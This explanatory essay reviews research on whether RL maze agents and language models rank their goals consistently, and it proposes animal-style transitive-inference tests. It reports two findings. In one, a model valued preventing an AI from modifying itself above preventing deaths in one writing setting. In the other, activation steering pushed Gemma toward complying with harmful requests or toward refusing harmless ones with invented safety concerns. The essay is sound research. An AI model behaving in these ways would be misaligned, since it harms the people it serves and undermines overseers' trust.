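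Training on one goal at a time never required the agents to choose between two, so their choices could easily have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young assigned each agent 24 scores, one per object. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. On average, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of those remaining pairs. The average covers nearly 300 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. If an agent's preference in each pair had been unrelated to its preferences in the others, the figure would have been about 50%.

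Brown and Young held those pairs back from their own calculation, not from the agent, which had trained on almost none of the 276 pairs. Their test is therefore whether an observer can predict some of the agent's choices from others, whereas in the animal task the animal itself has to work out the new pair from the trained ones.

### What a score model claims

Brown and Young used a score model, which makes the chance of choosing an option depend on the difference between two scores:

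P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[score(A) − score(B)]))

In the Bradley–Terry model, two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other, and an option that scores 1 higher has a 73% chance. Elo chess ratings use a rescaled version of this model.

The model rules out choices that go round in a loop, and it also sets the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over another equal to the difference in their scores. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The log-odds of choosing A over C are therefore the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C. If an agent chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the odds are 4 and 2.33. Adding their logarithms is the same as multiplying the odds, which gives 9.33, or a 90% chance of choosing A over C.

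An agent could miss that figure and still have a consistent order. With the same two preferences, three common standards of consistency require the following:

| Standard | Required chance of choosing A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 80% |
| Score model | 90% |

The 89.73% figure is based only on which object the agent preferred, so it doesn't show that log-odds add. It also leaves out pairs on which the agent's choices were split more evenly than 55 to 45, where loops are most likely. The size of the errors is more informative, with the predicted chance of choosing an object off by about 9 percentage points on average. Random variation in 100 choices would explain at most about 4 of those points. But the agents often reached neither object, which left fewer choices to count, so the errors could come from noise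 or from a real failure of the model.

Fitting scores can't by itself show that an agent has a ranking, because the method produces scores for any set of choices. If an agent's preferences form a rock-paper-scissors loop and are all equally strong, the best-fitting scores are equal, as in the regression, and predict 50% for every pair. Only comparing these predictions with the agent's actual choices reveals the mismatch. The method also defines a larger gap between scores as a more reliable choice, so finding a distance effect among fitted scores isn't separate evidence of an ordering.

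### Ranking or resemblance?

An agent trained to reach a red cross might head for whichever object looks more like a red cross. Resemblance to a fixed object is a single quantity, so the agent's choices would be consistent even though it had never learned an order. In the animal task, experimenters try to rule this out by using arbitrary items, chosen so that B looks no more like A than D does.

Brown and Young's data fit this explanation well. They also tried describing each agent with only ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and scoring an object by adding the numbers for its colour and its shape. By their measure of fit, this improved on random guessing about 88% as much as using 24 separate scores did.

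Shape usually mattered more than colour, as other researchers have found with this type of image-processing network. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, but the one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Earlier goals also continued to have some influence on agents' preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the first interfered with the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

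Brown and Young predict these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients, which estimates an agent's scores from its training history alone. In a simplified version, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's score is the sum of its two values. Training raises the goal's score until it reaches a ceiling *T*. Each stage therefore adds (*T* − the goal's current score)/2 to the value of the goal's colour and the same amount to the value of its shape. If all values start at 0 and *T* is 2, training produces these values:

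| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that starts with the blue diamond keeps all the values it learned from that object, because nothing in the second stage lowers them. An agent that starts with the red diamond already gives the red cross a score of 1 because the cross is red, which leaves only 1 more point to share between "red" and "cross".

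The red diamond then ends with a score of 2.5 and the red cross with 2, so the agent should choose its old goal over its current one 62% of the time. In the full method, the values of different features change at different speeds, and training on one feature can change the value of another. With its fitted numbers, this method predicts about 61% for this case if each stage runs until the scores settle. A developer who assumed that an agent mainly wants whatever it trained on last would predict the wrong goal here.

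Psychologists call the interference between goals "blocking". Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, one of the reward rules Wynne tested on transitive inference, produces blocking in the same way, because the cues present on a trial share whatever is left to learn.

The full method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Excluding near-ties and runs in which the agent reached neither object, it correctly predicted which object the agent preferred 79% of the time. A version that used only the last stage of training was right 72% of the time. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so order matters less overall than the red diamond example suggests. Numbers fitted only to agents with one goal also predicted the choices of agents with two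 goals, with about half the error of random guessing.

This success favours item value over an internal ordering, since the method works out an agent's scores from which objects earned reward and how training on one feature affects the others. But it doesn't test the two explanations against each other, because the agents never learned anything about order that could conflict with value. Brown and Young hope eventually to predict a language model's motives from its training in a similar way. They haven't yet shown that this works, and finding the relevant features may be much harder when they are less obvious than colour and shape.

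### Utilities fitted to language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that most later work on language models' preferences builds on. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time and asked each model which state it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because 500 descriptions make 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the pairs likely to be most informative.

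They fitted a score model that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and an amount of noise σ(*x*), and the chance of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)])

where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The largest models' preferences also contained very few loops. Fewer than 1% of trios formed one, compared with 25% for a model that answers at random. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

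The low rate of loops is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also depends on how decisive a model is. Suppose a chooser has one fixed set of scores, and picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If it is asked about each pair once, its answers will form a loop about 22% of the time. If both percentages are 95% instead, the loop rate drops to 0.5%, even though the chooser has a single ranking in both cases. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, which could account for much of the fall in loops.

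The range of outcomes also matters, because almost any sensible chooser will be decisive about outcomes that are far apart in value, much as an animal can easily choose between A and E. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human judgments about long answers to questions, provides a comparison with options that are closer together. It reports that when language models judged the answers, loops appeared in 4.7% of the testable trios for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Some of these loops could also be noise around a single ranking.

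A model's answers may also depend on which option comes first. Mazeika and colleagues presented pairs in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) examined choices between short-term and long-term options in 30 models. Several model families often reversed their choice when the options swapped places, especially for periods of one to five years. Averaging the two orders is reasonable if position has a small effect, but it can hide that a model has no preference.

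Economic choices give clearer results, but they are also an easier test. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, stating the expected return and risk of each. The models' choices were almost perfectly transitive, but a model could compare the investments by applying the same rule to the stated numbers each time. This is like giving an animal rods of visibly different lengths, which Wynne warned against. The result shows that a model applies a consistent rule, but not that it has learned a ranking.

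Buchanan and Foster also point out that a language model always has one score for each possible answer within a given prompt. Its final layer assigns a number to every token, and the difference between the numbers for "A" and "B" sets the odds of choosing each one. A score model will therefore fit any single question, so testing it requires checking whether an option keeps its score when the question changes. In these experiments it often didn't, although the order of preference was fairly stable. Moving an investment to another place in the list could change its score, and adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other.

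### Loops that noise may not explain

The best evidence against a single ranking comes from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). They asked seven open models about four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in moral dilemmas, US cities and radioactive isotopes. In the dilemmas, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. They asked about every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four wordings, to estimate the probability of each choice.

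Chawla and colleagues then tested strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Choosing A over C only 75% of the time would be a shortfall of 5 points. They averaged these shortfalls over all trios and compared the average with what a single noisy ranking would produce. The shortfalls were larger than expected in nearly every case. They remained significant for every model and set of items when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed, so neither wording nor order explains the inconsistency.

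The test assumes that every item's score is equally noisy. The model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so a single ranking can fail the test. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, but A's noise is 3 while the others' is 0.5. A then beats B 63% of the time and B beats C 92% of the time, but A beats C only 74% of the time. This is 18 points below the 92% needed to pass, even though the average utilities have a clear order.

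Stable loops are harder to explain away because independent noise of this kind can't produce them. Chawla and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. But with 19,600 trios to search, a single example could be due to chance. The average shortfall also doesn't distinguish loops from milder inconsistencies.

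Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may have several rankings and use one of them for each answer. Its choices can then be inconsistent even if each ranking is consistent, just as consistent voters can produce an inconsistent group, a result long known in social choice theory. If a model answers equally often from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The researchers fitted mixtures of up to five rankings and tested them on pairs they had held back. The mixtures usually predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and isotopes and small or absent for jokes and cities.

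One ranking was enough to describe the choices Google's Gemma 4 31B made on moral dilemmas, and it favored protecting children and pregnant women. Describing the other six models' choices took the equivalent of about two to five rankings. Gemma 4's choices about jokes took about three, so a model with a single ranking in one domain can have several in another.

Needing several rankings doesn't necessarily mean a model has several sets of values. Four of the seven models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, where a single order is correct. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", which could also explain some of the moral results. They haven't checked the rankings against the models' internal activity or written reasoning. If a model uses one ranking at a time, its answers within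 one conversation might be more consistent with each other than its answers across separate conversations.

Another way to avoid assuming a ranking is to fit a model that can represent loops. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one called the General Preference Model, which gives each option a list of numbers instead of a single score. In a simple case, the options are points on a circle, and the strength of a preference between two options is the sine of the angle from one to the other. Rock, scissors and paper, spaced 120 degrees apart, then each beat the next by the same amount. If such a model predicted choices left out of the fitting no better than a score model, that would be much better evidence for a single ranking than a good fit from the score model alone.

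### The order changes with the setting

A model can rank outcomes consistently within each setting but differently across settings. The monkeys that Wen and colleagues trained kept a different order for each background. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in five language models. They used 50 outcomes, including lives saved, sums of money and threats to the model itself, and asked about every pair in five settings. In one setting, the model received only the question. In the others, it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

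The overall rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, yet 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Both results can be true because the outcomes cover such a wide range. Most of the correlation comes from large differences between categories, such as ranking a life saved above a sum of money and both above a debt, so the order within each category can change without lowering it much. Within a single category, the correlation between two settings was sometimes as low as 0.4.

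Some of the changes matter for safety. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. The same was true for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three settings. A developer who tested only the bare question would have missed this.

Trhlik and colleagues also report that the ratio between two outcomes' utilities typically varied by a factor of 2.47 between the highest and lowest settings. That figure probably overstates the models' instability, because the highest of five noisy estimates will exceed the lowest even with no real change, and a ratio can vary widely when its denominator is close to zero. Averaging over pairs of settings gives a factor of 1.55. The changes in rank are better evidence of instability, since rewording the question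 or changing how randomly the model picked its words had much less effect in a related experiment on country rankings.

It's less clear whose preferences changed. A model writing a Reddit post may choose what it expects a Reddit user to choose, and Trhlik and colleagues don't distinguish this from a change in the model's own preferences. The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to predict what the model will do, because the model will always be acting in some setting.

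Fitted utilities may also have limited influence on behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that models' measured preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. So a ranking based on answers to hypothetical questions may be a poor predictor of how hard an agent will work for the outcomes at the top.

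### One direction and several personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences in the internal activity of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They showed a model two tasks, such as a maths problem and a request for a story, and had it choose one to complete. They used Mazeika's method to fit a utility for each of 6,000 tasks from these choices, then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activity at the end of the prompt.

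The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. For topics the probe hadn't trained on, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on another network's representation of the text did worse, which suggests that the models' activity contains more than a description of each task.

These correlations can't show that the preferences form one ranking, because the researchers had already reduced the choices to one utility per task. If a model's choices had contained loops, fitting the utilities would have removed them before the researchers used the probe.

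The intervention is more convincing. Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to Gemma's activity while it processed one task and subtracted it while it processed the other. The chance that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to 99% depending on which task received the addition, even when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The intervention worked best at layer 23, but the probe predicted best at layer 32, which is further evidence that the best layer for prediction isn't always the best layer for intervention.

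The same intervention failed to control Qwen's choices, even though Qwen's probe had the higher correlation. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen may respond differently to a change in a single layer because its design sends each token through only some parts of the network. The evidence that Qwen uses the direction is so far only correlational.

In Gemma, the direction seems to represent more than an order of tasks. It also separates true statements from false ones. Pushing the model's activity along it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, and pushing the opposite way made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. The direction may encode how favourably the model evaluates whatever it is reading. That would make it closer to a value than to a position in a series, but nobody has yet tested these two explanations against each other in this model.

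Gilg and colleagues also tested prompts that tell the model to play a different character. They took 500 harmful tasks, each with a harmless version, and wrote the start of the model's reply as if it had agreed to help. With no character, Gemma's probe scored the harmless tasks 4.52 points higher on average. When the prompt gave the model an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. A probe on the other network's representation of the same conversations showed no reversal, so the text alone probably doesn't explain the change. The reversal was clear only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read its activity at the end of the reply. In Qwen, the gap shrank but didn't reverse.

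Gemma therefore doesn't have one fixed ranking of tasks, but its characters may partly share a scale on which to rank them. The original probe moved the choices of six characters almost as strongly as it moved the default model's, from about 5% to 95% on average. It predicted their preferences less well. For the evil character, the correlation was 0.24, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation in its utilities. That is still better than assuming that the evil character wants what the default model wants, since their utilities had a correlation of −0.15. For a version of Qwen that the researchers had fine-tuned to be sadistic, the probe's predictions were essentially useless, so the shared scale may not survive a change to the model's weights. (It did partly survive milder changes in a small Llama model.)

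Even in Gemma, the experiment doesn't show that the model normally chooses between tasks by comparing their positions along this direction, because a strong enough push could override whatever process usually decides. Gilg and colleagues also found other directions, at right angles to this one, that predicted the preferences. A more precise test would move one task along the original direction by just the distance that separates it from another. If the model compares positions, its preference should reverse at about the point where the first task passes the second.

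## Adapting the animal tests to an agent's goals

To test whether an agent combines separate comparisons into a ranking, a researcher has to control which comparisons it learns. The researcher could train a maze agent much as experimenters train pigeons. The agent would learn the six adjacent pairs from a series of seven objects, A to G, and the researcher would then observe which object it heads for in pairs it has never seen.

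*Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory* (2019) describes a similar task, built in the Unity game engine, in which an agent meets pairs of coloured objects one at a time, in scrambled order. It has to pick the higher-valued object to move on to the next pair. It then faces a challenge pair, the second object from each end of the series (B and D in a series of five). The series has five to eight objects, and some versions of the task use colours kept out of training.

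That task tests only one pair per series, always the two objects next to the ends. An agent could pass by finding the object that never lost and choosing the one that lost only to it, without ordering the objects between the tested two. A fuller version would test every novel pair that excludes the end objects.

### A maze with seven objects

The agent could be much like those that Brown and Young trained. Every training maze would contain two neighbours from the series, such as C and D. The agent would earn 1 point for reaching C and nothing for reaching D, and the run would end when it reached either. Training would continue until the agent chose correctly at least 95% of the time on each of the six pairs.

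The researcher would then freeze the agent's weights, so it couldn't learn from the test, and run it on all 15 novel pairs. With 1,000 mazes per pair, chance would rarely move a result by more than 3 percentage points.

Both objects should be the same number of steps from the start. With Brown and Young's penalty of 0.1 points per step, an agent would score higher by taking the wrong object whenever it was more than 11 steps nearer than the right one.

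The objects also need to look different from one another, because Brown and Young's agents tended to pursue anything that shared a colour or shape with an earlier goal. Random patterns would be better than plain colours, because an image mixes its colours from three channels, which makes seven unrelated colours hard to find. Yellow, for example, uses both red and green. To cancel out any remaining resemblance, the researcher could train seven agents and rotate the objects through the ranks so that each object takes every rank once.

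The software should also record every object the agent reaches in training. As with pigeons, an agent's mistakes could leave B with a better record of reward than D, so researchers need the actual record to work out what the item-value explanation predicts.

### What each explanation predicts

The last column shows which explanations make the same prediction, or nearly the same.

| Test | Pair memory | Item value | Internal ordering | Step-by-step linking | Predictions that coincide |
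|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner novel pairs | Chance | Correct, if training spreads the values out | Correct | Correct | Value, ordering, linking |
| Distance, among inner novel pairs | No effect | Usually better when further apart | Better when further apart | Usually worse or slower when further apart | Value, ordering |
| End items | No effect | Better | Usually better | Little effect | Value, ordering |
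| Massed training on F against G | No change | F gains on B to E | Little change | No change | Memory, ordering, linking |
| List linking | Chance across the lists | Mostly follows each item's place in its own list | First list above the second | First list above the second, but worse or slower over long distances | Ordering, linking |
| One exception, E beats C | Learns it, and nothing else changes | Can't learn it along with C over D and D over E | Can't learn it along with C over D and D over E | Learns it, and other answers stay the same | Value, ordering |
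| Erasing the rank direction | No change | Preferences on novel pairs disappear | Preferences on novel pairs disappear | Little change | Value, ordering |

Above-chance choices on inner novel pairs rule out pure pair memory but little else. Value transfer can favour B over D. Allen points out that C against E is a better test because the neighbours of C and E are all rewarded equally often. Value could still transfer from A through B to C, but this explanation becomes less plausible with each extra step.

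**Distance.** Of the six inner novel pairs, three are at distance 2, two at distance 3 and one at distance 4. The reversed effect predicted under linking has appeared in REMERGE, a learning model in which activity spreads from one remembered pair to another through the items they share. When Jensen and colleagues compared six learning models in 2019, REMERGE did worse at larger distances and was close to chance beyond distance 2.

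A maze agent without memory probably couldn't link pairs, because it processes each image in a single pass and can't carry an intermediate conclusion from one image to the next. Russin and colleagues suggest that the fixed depth of language models similarly limits how many steps they can complete in one pass. To test linking fairly, the researcher would have to give the agent a memory or display the pairs in the maze.

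The end-item test is the least useful. Even a learner that links pairs might do better on end items, because a search that starts from an end item can go in only one direction.

Massed training on one pair, such as F against G, should raise F's value without changing its rank. An agent that uses an internal ordering should therefore be unaffected, but this prediction holds better in principle than for actual models. Jensen and colleagues gave their models 132 extra trials of F against G. This impaired the Elo model almost exactly as it did Q-learning. Betasort fell to chance on every pair that did not include G, although its order returned within 20 trials once it got feedback on all the pairs. REMERGE was unaffected.

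F's value may already be near its limit, as D's may have been in the pigeons, and then the test would show nothing. If the extra training does change the agent, the reason may be that the agent has forgotten the other pairs. Giving a copy the same amount of extra training on A against B would help to detect forgetting, because raising A's value wouldn't put any object out of order.

**List linking.** The agent would learn a second series, H to N, and then a single pair joining the two. None of the six models that Jensen and colleagues simulated, including betasort, linked the lists, so the prediction that the first list ranks above the second again comes from the general idea. The researcher could teach one copy of the agent that G beats H and another that N beats A. If the agent joins the lists, the first copy should choose B over I and the second should choose I over B. Pairs within each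 list need testing too, because in monkeys, compressed reward values could partly imitate a joined order.

One exception to the order creates a loop that no single scale can represent, and a learner that combines ranks with memory of specific pairs ends up with distorted ranks. In Cheng and Lippl's equations for networks with a fixed hidden layer, with seven objects and a conjunctivity factor of 0.2, the exception reduces B's lead over F from 0.93 to 0.55 and its lead over E from 0.65 to 0.11. B would still win both comparisons, so the researcher should look for less reliable choices rather than reversals, or use a longer series.

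After the rank direction is erased, the agent might choose badly because it can no longer find its way. Mazes with only one object would reveal this. If the agent still reaches that object by a short route but chooses at chance between B and D, the damage is probably specific to the comparison.

Most of these tests don't separate item value from internal ordering, so the researcher should also give larger rewards for correct choices of D, as experimenters did with monkeys. The agent's weights would be frozen and it would get no feedback during the test, so it couldn't learn then that the object with the larger reward was the wrong choice.

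### Success and failure can both mislead

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) argue in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* that psychological tests can lead researchers to credit machines with abilities they lack, or to miss abilities they have. Animal researchers have made both mistakes. Dogs seemed unable to track a hidden reward when an experimenter moved it in a container behind a screen, but it turned out that the container distracted them and they were tracking the container instead. Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s, was responding to cues his owner gave unconsciously.

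Voudouris and colleagues give a parallel for each. Language models have done poorly at adding large numbers partly because they process common groups of digits as single symbols, and they do much better when researchers reduce that problem. Image-recognition networks can seem as capable as people, but their accuracy collapses when someone changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

In the maze, an agent might fail on B against D because it has trouble telling the two patterns apart. Measuring its accuracy on the trained pairs in new mazes would show whether it does. It might also succeed because B looks like A, so the objects' ranks need to vary between agents. These checks take little effort, and without them neither success nor failure on B against D is much evidence about whether the agent holds a single ranking.

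Guez and Audley (2013), in *Transitive or Not*, raise a deeper objection, that most series tasks give animals neither an explicit transitive relation nor an ordered set. Researchers who treat a choice of B as an inference have to assume that the animal supplied one of these itself, which is very hard to check. They argue that, for the same reason, failing the task doesn't show that an animal can't make the inference.

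The criticism applies fully to the maze, and it's a good reason not to describe success as logical reasoning. It matters less for testing whether the agent's preferences form one ranking, because an agent can have a ranking even if the evidence didn't require one.

One control that Guez and Audley propose tests the opposite relation. In a maze, a coloured border could signal that the lower-ranked object now earns the point. The agent would learn what the border means with other objects, then face B and D inside it. Choosing D would show that the agent isn't simply drawn to B, though it could make that choice by reversing either the objects' values or their positions in the ranking.

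*Transitive inference in non-humans?* (Phillips, 2022) suggests making the order visible. A screen would show all the adjacent pairs, with a red dot beside one item in each to mark the order's direction. The animal would touch the dotted items in sequence and then choose between two inner items with no dot. The important evidence would be a correct choice the first time the animal saw an entirely new series. For an agent, a panel in the maze could display the pairs the same way, with new objects in every run. However, this would test reasoning from given comparisons, which an agent could do well without having a stable ranking of its own goals.

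### When the ranking is the agent's own

When the experimenter has ranked seven objects, the experimenter knows the distance between B and F. To study what a trained agent already prefers, however, the researcher has to estimate the ranks from the agent's choices, which can easily make the test circular.

Suppose an agent has no preferences and chooses at random, 20 times for each of the 21 pairs of seven options. Some options will win more often by luck. If the researcher ranks the options by total wins and tests the ranking on the same choices, the top option will beat the bottom one about 61% of the time on average, while the higher of two neighbouring options will win only about 52% of the time. This distance effect appears even though the agent has no ranking, because the totals used to rank two options include their wins against each other.

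Estimating the ranks from half the choices and measuring the distance effect in the other half would remove the effect of luck, but not of stable quirks. An agent with a fixed but arbitrary answer for every pair would repeat those answers in both halves, so the false distance effect would remain. When testing X against Y, it is safer to estimate their ranks only from how each did against other options.

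Even then, a distance effect would show only that the agent's choices fit a common scale. To test whether the agent combines comparisons, the researcher has to teach it something new. Suppose its existing order is A to G. The researcher could teach one copy that a new option, X, falls between A and B, and another copy that X falls between F and G. In both cases, X beats one option and loses to another, so its planned reward record is the same. An agent that fits X into its ranking should choose X over D in the first copy and D over X in the second. A rule that fits differences between scores would also pass, but a rule that averages past rewards would not.

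Another problem is that pretrained models may already know the order being tested. Allen compares the pigeon's task to learning the alphabet from scattered pairs such as WX, DE and JK. A language model learned the alphabet before the experiment, so it already knows the order of items labelled A to G. Real objects cause a similar problem. Russin and colleagues found that the better a model knew an order, the worse it did when a list reversed it. The researcher should use invented items, test the model on every pair before training, and teach some copies of the model the reverse order. If the copies do equally well on both orders, earlier knowledge probably doesn't explain the results.

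The order of the options and the model's persona can also shift its choices. Jensen and colleagues put the correct picture on each side of the screen equally often in their massed-training experiment, and each question to a model should likewise appear in both orders. The researcher should report the result for each order as well as the average, which can hide a bias towards one position. The researcher should first test whether ranks estimated under one persona predict choices under that persona, and then test separately whether they predict choices under another. If they fail the second test, the agent could still have a ranking within each persona.

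### Substitutes for reaction time

Reaction times are useful because they can vary even when a subject rarely makes mistakes. In the massed-training experiment, the students' distance effect was clearer in their response times than in their accuracy. The monkeys answered with eye movements in about a quarter of a second, close to the fastest they could manage, so their times carried little information. A network that answers in a single pass does the same amount of computation for every pair, so its response times carry even less.

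The easiest replacement is the *answer margin*, the gap between the network's outputs, which Singh used to measure confidence. It varies even when a network makes no errors. Cheng and Lippl reason that small random changes in the input are more likely to reverse an answer with a small margin, so the margin should predict accuracy. But the margin measures how strongly the network favours an answer, not how much computation it used to reach it. Further training can also widen every margin without changing the order. In a maze, the outputs are moves, so the margin is informative only at a junction where the routes to the two objects separate.

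Path length may be a better measure for a maze agent. An agent that hesitates between B and C might start towards one and turn back, and the researcher can count the steps beyond the shortest route. An agent that navigates poorly also takes extra steps. Running the same maze again with the objects swapped, and once with a single object, would help to separate indecision from poor navigation. A skilled agent that is penalised for every step may always take the shortest route, in which case its path length will be as uninformative as the monkeys' reaction times.

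For a language model, the closest measure to thinking time is the number of reasoning tokens, which grew with distance when models had to link new comparisons. This number also depends on how the developer trained the model to write, so a long answer may reflect style more than difficulty. Russin and colleagues partly avoided this problem by limiting the number of tokens and measuring how accuracy changed. The human equivalent is a time limit, and they cite work in which people under time pressure relied more on their existing beliefs when judging an argument. Limiting tokens still can't reveal any steps the model takes without writing them down.

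### What networks make easier

Animals remember earlier tests. The monkeys at Columbia, for example, came to expect the first pair to be at the bottom of the ranking. But a researcher can save a trained agent and run each test on a fresh copy, so that the massed-training test can't affect the list-linking test. Miconi and Kay ran 2,000 copies of one trained network, each with its own random set of items.

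The researcher can also choose the agent's whole history. Brown and Young trained 298 agents through 190 different sequences of goals. The closest equivalent with animals is to raise them in the laboratory, where experiences outside the experiment may still affect the results. Resetting an agent also lets the researcher repeat one stage of training with a single change, such as a larger reward for D, and see the effect of that change alone.

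Researchers can temporarily remove one line of activity from a network while leaving everything else in place, then restore it and try another. Nobody can do this in the brain of a pigeon that chooses B over D, so some of the questions that are hardest to answer in animals are easier to approach in networks.

Two thousand copies of one agent still count as one subject, though, so testing them all can give a false sense of certainty. They may all share a quirk that arose by chance in training. Kay and colleagues found that networks with the same design and perfect training scores could differ in whether they solved every novel pair, so researchers need to test many agents trained separately from different starting weights. That may be too expensive for large language models, and a researcher may have only one to study.
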